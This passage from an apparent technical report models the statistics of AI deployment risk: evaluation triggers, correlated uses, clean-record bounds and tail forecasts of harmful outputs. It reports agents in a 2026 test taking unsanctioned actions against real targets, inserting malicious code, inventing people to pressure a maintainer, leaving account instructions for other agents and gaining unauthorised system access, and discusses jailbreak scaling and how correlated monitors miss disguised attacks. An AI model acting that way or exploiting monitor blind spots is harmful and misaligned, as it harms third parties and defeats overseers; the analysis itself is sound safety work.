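Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues criticise current safety frameworks for scheduling new assessments around training, so nobody examines a scaffold that changes in between. However, Measure 1.2 of the European Commission's chapter in the Code of Practice requires signatories to run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at appropriate trigger points throughout a model's life. It gives six examples of what can define a trigger point, and each would be useful in Company A's rollout.

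| Trigger point | Example for Company A | Hazard it helps to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A test every month during general release | Staying |
| Training compute | Further training between two stages | Entering |
| Development stage | The end of training, before internal use | Entering |
| User access | The first outside testers, then the public | Entering |
| Inference compute | A higher token limit per task | Entering |
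| Affordances (what the model is able to act on) | A new tool that runs code | Entering |

Only the time trigger catches crossings that occur because users find better methods, without any change by the company. If the model has not crossed the threshold on entry to general release, the chance that it crosses in this way during that stage is 1 − 0.97³, or 8.7%. A company that tests only when it changes something would have no scheduled test for these crossings.

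The other triggers work best before the change they refer to. In Company A's general release, 5 of the 13.3 percentage points of hazard arise on entry, so more than a third of the crossings in that stage would happen on the first day. If the company tests the model with the tools and token limits that the public will get, it can catch many of these before anyone outside has access. Under Measure 7.6, if a signatory deliberately changes a model already on the market and the change undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, it must complete a full new risk assessment before making the change available. The measure's examples include further training, additional tools and more computing at the time of use.

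Measure 7.6 also requires an updated report on a company's most capable models at least every six months. That interval is too long to be Company A's only time trigger, since its whole rollout takes six months. A signatory can skip the update if the model's capabilities and affordances have not changed. If users have found a much better harness for the same model, a company might argue that nothing has changed, even though the model can now do more in practice.

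Abraham and Bucknall propose another set of triggers, based on changes in capability, drift in behaviour and changes to individual components. The drift trigger could help when a company does not announce its updates, because outsiders can run the same test repeatedly and check whether the answers change.

Signatories must also monitor their models after release. Measure 3.5 requires them to use their best efforts to gather information for their timeline estimates, and it suggests watching public forums and software repositories, where users share new harnesses. If someone publishes a harness that brings Company A's model within a few points of the threshold, the company should run its own test with that harness without waiting for the end of the month.

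## Allowing for correlation between uses of the same model

If one copy of Company A's model can complete the simulated attack in at least 10 of 20 attempts, so can every other copy with the same tools, budget and methods. General release might bring a thousand times as many uses as the tester stage. The extra uses make it more likely that someone discovers the ability, but not that the model has it, so they aren't separate chances of a crossing. Harmful outputs do accumulate, since every use can produce another one, but the uses are rarely independent.

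### One ability, many copies

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the model already has the ability when general release begins, and 1,000 people then use it. The chance that any of them is using a model with the ability is still 2%, because they all use the same model. Treating each user as an independent 2% chance would wrongly give 1 − 0.98^1000, which is almost 100%.

The number of uses does affect the chance of discovery. If the model has the ability, and each use independently has a 1% chance of revealing it, then

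chance of discovery within n uses = 2% × (1 − 0.99^n)

This is 1.3% after 100 uses and almost 2% after 1,000, and it can never go higher.

The 3% monthly hazard in Company A's general release comes from users finding better methods, so it is not a per-use rate, and extra users raise it only if they try something new. Fifty specialists who each build a different harness may test fifty times as many methods as ten thousand people who paste in the same prompt. A forecaster adjusting the hazard for a bigger release should therefore give more weight to the number of teams building harnesses or fine-tuning the model than to the number of queries.

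Even a very large number of failed uses is weak evidence about methods that nobody has tried. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k describes repeated sampling from the model as it is and "neither predicts nor bounds" what the model could do after more training. If some customers have fine-tuning access, a million failed queries from everyone else do not rule out a crossing.

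### Three cases with the same average rate

Suppose Company A wants to estimate the chance of at least one harmful output, such as a working attack on a live target, during 1,000 uses. Its best estimate of the per-use rate is 0.001, so it expects one such output on average. The chance of at least one depends on how correlated the outcomes are across uses, as three cases show.

- **Independent uses.** The rate is exactly 0.001, and the outcome of one use reveals nothing about the next.
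- **Uncertain rate.** All 1,000 uses share one rate, but the company doesn't know it. It describes its uncertainty with a Beta(0.1, 99.9) distribution. The mean of a Beta(α, β) distribution is α/(α + β), here 0.1/100 or 0.001. Most of the probability lies very close to zero, with a small chance of a much higher rate.
- **Hidden flaw.** There is a 1% chance that the model has a flaw that makes the rate 0.1. Otherwise the rate is zero.

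| Case | Expected events | Chance of at least one | Average number if there are any | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent uses | 1 | 63% | 1.6 | about 1 in 9 million |
| Uncertain rate | 1 | 21% | 4.7 | 2.8% |
| Hidden flaw | 1 | 1% | 100 | 1% |

If 1,000 uses are independent and each has a 0.1% chance of producing the event, the chance of at least one event is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. If the event can happen only because of a hidden flaw, which has a 1% chance of existing and would almost certainly produce at least one event in 1,000 uses, the chance is about 1%.

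For the uncertain rate, the company has to average (1 − p)^n over every possible rate p. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the answer in terms of the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole:

chance of no event = [Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + n)] / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + n)]

With α = 0.1, β = 99.9 and n = 1,000, this is 79%, which leaves 21% for at least one event.

In every row, multiplying the chance of at least one event by the average number of events when any occur gives one. So if a company reports only "one expected event", readers can't tell whether a single incident is likely or there is a small chance of a hundred.

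### Why a shared rate makes a clean record more likely

The reason is easiest to see with two uses. If the rate is p, the chance that neither use produces an event is (1 − p)². If p is uncertain, with a mean of m, the average of this over all the possible rates is

(1 − m)² + variance of p

A variance can't be negative, so uncertainty about a shared rate can only make two clean uses more likely.

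The same holds for any number of uses, because the curve (1 − p)^n bends upwards. (Its second derivative, n(n − 1)(1 − p)^(n−2), is never negative.) On such a curve, the average of the heights at several points is at least the height at the average point, a result called Jensen's inequality. So the average of (1 − p)^n is at least (1 − m)^n, and

chance of at least one event ≤ 1 − (1 − m)^n

For example, suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0 or 0.002. The chance of no event in 1,000 uses is 100% at the lower rate and 13.5% at the higher one, for an average of 57%. If the rate were known to be 0.001, the chance would be 37%.

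The independent figure is therefore an upper limit when uses share an uncertain rate and the mean rate is right, but not when uses are negatively correlated. If exactly one prompt out of 1,000 works, and attackers share notes so that nobody repeats a failure, they will succeed within 1,000 attempts, so the chance of an event is 100% even though the mean rate is 0.001. Only the expected number of events, n × m, is an upper limit in all cases.

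Which uses share a rate also matters. Suppose now that each prompt has its own rate, drawn independently from the Beta(0.1, 99.9) distribution, instead of all prompts sharing a single rate for the model.

| How the 1,000 uses divide | Chance of at least one event |
|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 1,000 times | 21% |
| 10 prompts, 100 times each | 50% |
| 100 prompts, 10 times each | 62% |
| 1,000 prompts, once each | 63% |

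If every use has a new prompt, variation between prompts does not affect the total chance of an event. Testers who run the same few prompts repeatedly may have a much lower chance of seeing an event than the same number of customers sending their own requests. A flaw in the model itself does not average out this way, because every customer uses the same model.

### What 1,000 uses are worth

Statisticians measure how closely outcomes in a group agree with the intraclass correlation, ρ. For uses that share an uncertain rate,

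ρ = variance of the rate / [m × (1 − m)]

The correlation ρ is 0 if the rate is certain, and 1 if all uses always have the same outcome. For a beta distribution it simplifies to 1/(α + β + 1), which gives 0.0099 for the uncertain rate. The hidden flaw's rate has a variance of 0.01 × 0.1² − 0.001², or 0.000099, so its ρ is 0.099.

Even correlations this small have a large effect when events are rare. If one use produces an event, the chance that another given use also produces one is m + ρ(1 − m). This chance stays at 0.1% with independent uses, but rises to 1.1% with the uncertain rate and to 10% with the hidden flaw.

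Correlation multiplies the variance of the total number of events by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the number of uses by it gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The effective sample size for 1,000 uses is 92 with the uncertain rate and 10 with the hidden flaw. Adding more uses barely increases it, because it can't exceed 1/ρ. With the uncertain rate, a million uses would be equivalent to only 101 independent ones.

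The effective sample size measures how precisely a sample estimates an average over many possible models or prompts, and it doesn't belong in the formula for the probability of at least one event. Treating the sample as 92 independent uses at a rate of 0.001 would give a 9% chance, when the correct figure is 21%. The effective sample size also depends on which rate Company A wants to estimate. If it wants the rate for one particular model on one particular prompt, and the outcomes are independent once that rate is fixed, 1,000 uses count as 1,000 observations. If it wants the average rate over all the prompts that customers might write, 1,000 uses of one prompt count as roughly one observation.

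Company A can get more information from the same number of test runs by spreading them over more prompts. Suppose uses of the same prompt have a ρ of 0.5. Then 1,000 runs give as much information as 182 independent runs if they are divided among 100 prompts, but only as much as 20 if they are divided among 10.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sent a model each safety-related prompt 100 times. At temperature 0, the least random setting, 5.5% of responses were harmful or otherwise unacceptable, compared with 7.6% at temperature 1. The failure rates varied a great deal between prompts.

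If the average failure rate is 5.5% and all responses are independent, someone who sends one prompt 100 times at temperature 0 has a 99.7% chance of at least one failure. If 5.5% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, the average is the same but the chance is 5.5%. A forecaster therefore needs the failure rate for each prompt. Broadwater's calculations assume independence, but the companion paper, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, acknowledges that responses may be correlated and that the uncertainty estimates may then be too optimistic.

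### Fast for each prompt, slow for the average

Differences between prompts also explain an odd pattern in how success grows with repeated attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed two sets of results. In one, Brown and colleagues had small language models attempt 128 maths problems many times. In the other, Hughes and colleagues tried to jailbreak (get answers that should be refused from) Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B with 159 harmful prompts.

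For any single problem, the chance of at least one success approached 1 exponentially as the number of attempts, k, grew. This matches the formula, in which the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks by a factor of 1 − p with each attempt.

The average over all the problems improved much more slowly. The remaining failure rate followed a power law, k^(−b), in which each tenfold increase in attempts divides the failures by the same factor. (Strictly, Schaeffer and colleagues plot the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost equal to the failure rate when success is nearly certain.)

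The average chance that every attempt fails falls more slowly as attempts increase, because the easy problems are soon solved and almost all the remaining failures come from problems with tiny success rates. Suppose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that k attempts all fail is 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. A problem with the average success rate of 50% would practically never fail 99 times in a row. After 99 attempts, more than 99% of the remaining failures come from problems with success rates below 5%.

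Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent b only if, near zero, the number of problems with success rate p varies as p^(b−1). For a Beta(α, β) distribution, b equals α. The uncertain rate in Company A's example has an α of 0.1, so ten times as many uses reduce the chance of a clean record by only about a fifth, from 79% after 1,000 uses to 63% after 10,000 and 50% after 100,000. If the uses were independent and had the same mean rate, the chance would be less than 1 in 20,000 after 10,000 uses.

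Llama 3 8B was an exception. All 159 prompts worked on it within the permitted number of attempts, so no nearly impossible prompts slowed the fall in its average failure rate, which was faster than any power law. Failure rates in real use may not follow a power law either. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the pattern is common in benchmarks partly because designers choose problems with a wide spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers are keener to report striking patterns.

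Company A can check by fitting a distribution to the success rates of its own test prompts. When Schaeffer and colleagues did this with simulated data, their error in b was about a tenth of the error from extending the average curve. An ordinary beta distribution may fit badly, because in many of their data sets no problem had a success rate above 1% or 10%. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a scaled beta distribution, with a maximum below 1, directly to the number of successes on each problem.

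The forecaster must also say whether the event is the success of a *particular* harmful request or of *at least one* harmful request. If 159 prompts have an average success rate of 1%, trying each of them once gives at least an 80% chance that one works. Getting a particular one to work may take thousands of attempts or more. Forecasting the most extreme result among many uses requires different statistics from either.

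### Counting runs instead of actions

In July 2026 AISI gave seven models a cyber challenge, with internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

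The 19 actions in 122 runs average 0.156 per run. If the actions were independent, a new run would have a 14% chance of containing at least one, and we would expect the 19 actions to fall in about 18 different runs. They fell in 10, so only 8% of runs contained any action. The gap is wider for ten new runs, where the chance of at least one action is 79% if we treat actions as independent and 57% if we use the observed share of runs with any action.

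AISI states that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents", because they came mostly from one agent's sustained effort. An agent that has set up a false identity is likely to use it several times, so the run is a better unit to count than the action.

The rate of these actions also differed between models. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. For ten new runs, these rates give a 90% chance of at least one action with Mythos 5 and 25% with Sol, so the overall 57% is not a good estimate for either model. The figure for Sol is based on only one run with any actions.

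The counts also give a rough value for ρ. Pick one of the ten runs at random and then a different run by the same model. The chance that the other run also contains an unsanctioned action is 9/10 × 8/42, or 17%, about twice the overall 8%. Rearranging the formula for the chance after one event gives

ρ = (17% − 8%) / (100% − 8%), or about 0.1

At that value, the 43 runs by Mythos 5 count as only about 8 independent runs as evidence of how models in general behave in this test, but they are much better evidence about Mythos 5 itself.

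They are still not 43 independent runs. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In a number of runs, AISI had also misconfigured the task so that it appeared to have no legitimate solution. *When More Sampling Hurts* separates the correlation that comes from sharing a problem (ρ_b) from any further correlation between attempts at that problem (ρ_w). Together they give

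ρ = ρ_b + (1 − ρ_b) × ρ_w

If ρ_b is 0.3, twenty runs on one task provide as much information as 3.0 independent runs. If shared accounts add a ρ_w of 0.2, the total ρ is 0.44 and the same twenty runs provide only as much as 2.1 independent runs. Evaluators can keep ρ_w near zero by isolating each run and deleting whatever it leaves behind.

Runs agree even more closely when they share a long history. Anthropic later replayed the AISI incident from one point in the transcript. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack on the software project in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The 83% is consistent with the 9 runs in 43 because most runs never reached that point. A hundred replays measure what Mythos 5 does in one situation, but not how often that situation arises.

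Anthropic's other incidents show how misleading an average over all uses can be. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. These involved seven runs, an average of about one per 69 million transcripts. But all seven took place in cyber tests that one outside partner had built and mistakenly left connected to the internet, and four had the same target. The average is far too low for another test with the same fault and probably too high for ordinary use. It is better to estimate the chance that such a fault exists and then the rate if it does, as in the hidden-flaw case.

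### When correlation raises the risk

For the same expected number of events, correlation lowers the chance of at least one but raises the chance of many. Suppose Company A's security team can deal with up to nine incidents at a time. The chance of ten or more is about 1 in 9 million if uses are independent, but 2.8% with the uncertain rate, which is more than 200,000 times as high.

Correlation also raises expected harm if incidents are worse in combination, as when attackers disable several hospitals in one night and patients have nowhere else to go. If total harm is proportional to the square of the number of events, it averages 2 units with independent uses, 12 with the uncertain rate and 101 with the hidden flaw. If each event does the same harm regardless of the others, the average is 1 unit in every case.

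Copies of one model are prone to this kind of clustering. A jailbreak posted online can work on all of them on the same day, and an update can introduce a fault into all of them at once. Agents may also communicate and act together, as those in the July 2026 OpenAI incident did. But a single fix can also remove a fault from every copy.

Correlation also weakens backup checks. Suppose Company A has two monitors, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. But suppose 90% of attacks are ordinary ones, of which each monitor misses 2%, and 10% are disguised in a way that fools each monitor 82% of the time. Each still misses 10% overall, but the chance that both miss is

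0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 6.8%

We calculate the chance that both monitors miss an attack in the same way as the chance of two clean uses. It is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate between attacks. This variance makes it more likely that both monitors will miss, just as variance in the rate of harmful outputs makes a clean record more likely.

Adding more monitors of the same kind helps little. Five independent monitors would all miss only 0.001% of attacks, but five that share this weakness would all miss 3.7%.

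Monitors are likely to share weaknesses if they are trained on the same data, run on copies of the same model or read the same evidence. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and these missed the incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software because they judged the environment to be simulated, based on the model's reasoning. The company's cyber classifiers would have blocked the upload. This is only one case, but a second monitor that relied on the same reasoning could easily have made the same mistake.

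Adding a second check of a different kind can help much more than adding a slightly better one of the same kind. If Company A replaces one of its two monitors with one that misses 10% of ordinary attacks and 10% of disguised ones, the chance that both monitors miss an attack falls from 6.8% to 1%, even though the new monitor is no more accurate on average than the old one. To find out how often its monitors miss the same attacks, the company should run both on the same set of attacks and count how many get past both, instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

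## Predicting a larger stage from the results of a smaller one

Suppose Company A's selected testers use the model 10,000 times and never get a harmful output, such as a working attack on a live target. General release could bring a million uses. The company wants to estimate how many harmful outputs to expect from those uses and how likely at least one is. The count of zero is only weak evidence for either estimate. Measuring how close each query came to producing a harmful output can improve both estimates, but it takes more work.

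### What a clean stage rules out

At a per-use rate of p, the chance that n independent uses are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean stage would have only a 5% chance of happening, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n = 2.996 / n ≈ 3 / n

If testers record 10,000 uses without a harmful output, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on the rate of harmful outputs. At that rate, a million uses in general release would produce about 300 harmful outputs, so the test results are compatible with any number from zero to about 300.

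The 95% means that if the rate were higher than 3 in 10,000, fewer than 5% of such stages would be clean. It is not the probability that the rate is below 3 in 10,000.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose Company A thinks harm rates of p and p/2 are equally likely. A clean stage, meaning n uses with no harm, multiplies the odds of the higher rate by [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n. With 10,000 uses and p at 1 in 1,000, the chance of the higher rate falls from 50% to less than 1%. With p at 1 in 10,000, it falls to 38%, and with p at 1 in 100,000, only to 49%. Clean results are therefore much weaker evidence against rare harms than against common ones. Even 100,000 independent prompts with no harm cannot halve the odds of the higher rate if p is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

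A test that better distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones helps more than a longer test. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark on which the two candidate rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000.

The rule of three requires the number of uses, which published results sometimes omit. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% without a denominator or a rounding rule may not mean zero events. A figure of 0.0% could be 4 events in 10,000, rounded down. When a report gives the count, readers can calculate the bound. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*,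 cite a test in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded work in 2,800 runs. If the runs were independent, that result still allows a rate as high as about 1 in 930.

### How much the prior decides

To turn a clean stage into a probability for the next one, the forecaster needs a prior, which is a distribution for the rate before seeing the results. With a Beta(α, β) prior and n clean uses, the chance of at least one event in the next m uses is approximately

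1 − [(β + n) / (β + n + m)]^α

The table shows the answers after 10,000 clean uses. The uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, a common default, puts more weight near 0 and 1. Beta(0.1, 99.9) is the distribution used for the uncertain rate in the correlation examples.

| Prior for the rate | Next 10,000 uses | Next 100,000 uses | Next million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
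| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 29% | 70% | 90% |
| Beta(0.1, 99.9) | 7% | 21% | 37% |
| 50% chance that the rate is exactly zero, otherwise uniform | 0.005% | 0.009% | 0.01% |

The testers' results are the same in every row, but the chance of an event in a million uses ranges from 0.01% to 99%. The chance in the last row is so low because a rate drawn uniformly would almost never produce 10,000 uses without an event, so nearly all the probability shifts to a rate of zero.

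None of these priors is neutral. A uniform prior gives a rate between 50% and 60% the same chance as one between 0% and 10%, which is implausible for a model that has already passed safety tests. Company A would do better to fit a prior to the rates its earlier models turned out to have, and to also publish the result under a second prior so that readers can see how much the result depends on the choice of prior.

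Aircraft engineers face the same problem on a larger scale. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that one type of aircraft may make 100 million to a billion flights, while there might be only 1,000 test flights before certification. It proposes requiring confidence at first only in the first six months of service, when the fleet is small. If those months pass without failures, they support a forecast for the next six, when the fleet is larger. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes similar staged plans for self-driving vehicles.

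This approach depends on having a good reason to believe that the system may have no fault at all. Under the uniform prior, doubling the total number of uses always brings a 50% chance of an event, however long the clean record. But suppose Company A is 90% sure that the rate is exactly zero. If z is that probability and p is the rate otherwise, the chance of an event in the next m uses is

(1 − z) × (1 − p)^n × [1 − (1 − p)^m] / [z + (1 − z) × (1 − p)^n]

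The company can calculate a worst case without knowing p by using the value of p that gives the highest probability. After 10,000 clean uses, the worst case is 2.6% for the next 10,000 uses and 7.3% for the next 100,000, and it never exceeds 10% however many uses follow.

We can rarely be so confident that a language model's rate is zero. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful questions that they were trained to refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When it answered each question 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

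### When the uses were not independent

The rule of three still holds if all 10,000 uses share one unknown rate and are otherwise independent, but it applies only to the model used in those 10,000 uses. If Company A updates the model before general release, the clean record covers only the old version.

Repeating prompts weakens the bound on the average rate across everything users might ask. Suppose the testers sent 100 different prompts 100 times each. If each prompt either always or never produces a harmful output, the 10,000 uses amount to only 100 observations. The bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 100, which allows 30,000 harmful outputs in a million uses. If the prompts' rates instead follow a beta distribution that gives uses of the same prompt a correlation of 0.5, the bound is about 6 in 1,000, still 19 times the bound for independent uses.

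Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive bounds for an assessor who doubts that tests are independent. They find, using a nuclear plant's safety system as an example, that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Software with too high a failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds that the assumption sometimes makes almost no difference, and that a clean record can even give less confidence than one with some failures. This can happen because, if the tests tend to repeat one another, a long run of passes may provide little more evidence than a single pass.

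### Forecasting from near misses

Even if a stage produces no harmful outputs, some of its queries may have been much more likely to produce one than others. One query may have had no chance of doing so and another a 1% chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast the risk in a larger deployment.

The prediction starts with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random output to that query shows the behaviour. A tester can estimate it by sampling many outputs to the same query. If the behaviour is producing one fixed sentence, the tester can calculate that sentence's probability directly from the model.

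To describe the riskiest queries, let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches (the top 1/n quantile). The highest elicitation probability in a test of 1,000 queries roughly estimates Q(1,000). A release with 100,000 queries will probably include some close to Q(100,000), but a test of 1,000 is too small to contain many such queries.

To extrapolate, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest of many draws, suggests that the top scores often behave like those of a Gumbel distribution. If so, the share S of queries that score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

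ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test by ordinary least squares. Since S is 1/n at the top 1/n quantile, the forecast is

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a, and Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. If Company A tests 1,000 queries and fits a line with a = −5.68 and b = −19.5, that factor is two-thirds.

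| Share of queries at least this risky | −ln Q(n) | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

Company A could only observe the top two rows. The others are forecasts.

From this curve Jones and colleagues forecast three measures of risk:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. They forecast it as Q(n), which is 1.7% for 100,000 queries in the example.
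- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. To forecast it, they find the n at which Q(n) equals the threshold. With a threshold of 1%, the answer here is about 1 query in 50,000.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one harmful output if each query gets one answer, or 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ). Extending the example's line to 100,000 queries gives about 12%.

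The aggregate risk is much higher than the worst-query risk because the small probabilities of many queries add up. An attacker may therefore succeed even though no single query works reliably.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries designed to extract harmful information. The researchers divided these into small test sets and much larger simulated deployments, forecast each deployment from its test set, and compared the forecast with the true value. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both.

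Forecasts of the worst-query risk among 90,000 queries, made from 900 queries, were within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Across all worst-query settings, including tests of only 100 queries, the share was 72%. The method was compared with a log-normal forecast, which fits a curve to all the test queries instead of the ten riskiest.

| Misuse forecast | Average error, Gumbel-tail fit | Average error, log-normal fit |
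|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Although 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. That 72% can contribute at most 0.72 to the average, so the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least about 3.5 orders of magnitude. A company that uses this method should publish a wide range around the forecast, but the method does not supply one.

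Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a release look safer than it is. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal forecasts.

Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller trial with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers and checked each for a keyword. The average error in worst-query risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, although these deployments had at most 10,000 queries. They also tested whether system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts missed the highest probability by an average of 5 percentage points. However,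 a model's choice between two listed options may be weak evidence of what it does when acting freely.

### When the larger stage brings different queries

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new applications for it. They suggest building test sets from past usage or from a small beta test.

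Company A needs to forecast the public stage from its results with selected testers, and this assumption is weakest there because the testers are vetted specialists and the public will ask different things. The company could reduce the mismatch by testing the new model on queries that the public sent to an earlier one, although these would not include requests that are worth making only to the new model.

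Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a response began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probabilities was too low for all eleven models. In one example with Qwen3-0.6B, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

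They trace the errors to three causes. Random noise in the ten highest scores tends to make the forecast slightly too high. The tail may also curve away from a straight line, which can push the forecast in either direction. Finally, the test may contain no examples of a rare but risky kind of query, which makes the forecast too low. If 1 query in 10,000 is of this kind, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none, while a deployment of 100,000 will include about ten. Drawing the line differently can't fix this, because the test contains no information about those queries.

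Jones and colleagues may have underestimated less often because their queries were probably more alike than real users' prompts. A single set of instructions produced all their queries for a given substance.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error on new prompts by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. A developer using this method would still need to check the forecast on kinds of query absent from training.

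### Measuring rates too rare to count

Every forecast of this type requires elicitation probabilities, and estimating small ones by sampling takes many outputs. A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would appear about ten times in a million outputs.

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that misbehaves more often, sample outputs from that version, and weight each harmful output by

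probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer with probability 1 in 100,000, and the unsafe version gives it with probability 1 in 100. The answer would appear about five times in 500 samples from the unsafe version. Each appearance counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer, because the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely to produce it, so the estimate for the original model is 0.005 / 500, or 1 in 100,000. In the paper's experiments, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer outputs.

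In the same study, another model paraphrased 309 harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to trick the target. One rewording raised Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. A low rate for one prompt is therefore poor evidence that the rate will be low when the same request is worded differently.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst-case risk in the remaining 70%, and the predictions were close. The test was easy, though, because they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every question in the larger set had a reworded copy in the smaller one, and the larger set was only 2.3 times as big. General release would be a much bigger step, with new questions rather than reworded ones.

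Reichherzer and colleagues published a related method, ALE, in October 2026. It estimates how often a fine-tuned model still fails in a way the fine-tuning was meant to prevent. Fine-tuning changes the probability of each next token, and ALE reverses that change until failures become common. A number α measures how far the reversal has gone. The fine-tuned model is at α = −1, the model before fine-tuning is at α = 0, and positive values go further in the unsafe direction.

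A scan that needs no labelled outputs picks a value α* at which failures are frequent but their logarithm should still be rising in a straight line. The evaluators then label one batch of about 1,000 outputs, which gives the failure rate P* at that point. The token probabilities of the failures also give the slope s, so the evaluators can follow the line back to the fine-tuned model:

ln P(−1) = ln P* − (α* + 1) × s

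In one example, 124 of 1,024 outputs (12%) failed at α* = 4.5. If the slope were 1.5, the fine-tuned model's failure rate would be 12% × e^(−8.25), or about 1 in 32,000. A direct test of 1,024 outputs would almost certainly find no failures.

Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 ALE estimates against direct counts, at rates down to about 1 in 100,000, and found that 37 were within a factor of three. One of the other four was about eight times too low. Importance sampling from the same batches was more accurate when the amplified model failed in the same ways as the real one, but when the two failed differently, one estimate was 77 times too low.

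Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's internals, and ALE requires the token probabilities of both versions, so developers can use these methods on their own models more easily than outsiders can. The evidence for ALE comes from one model with 8 billion parameters and short pieces of code. ALE also estimates the rate on given prompts, so a developer would still need a method like Jones and colleagues' to forecast the rate on queries it has not tested.

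### Multiplying a rate by a volume

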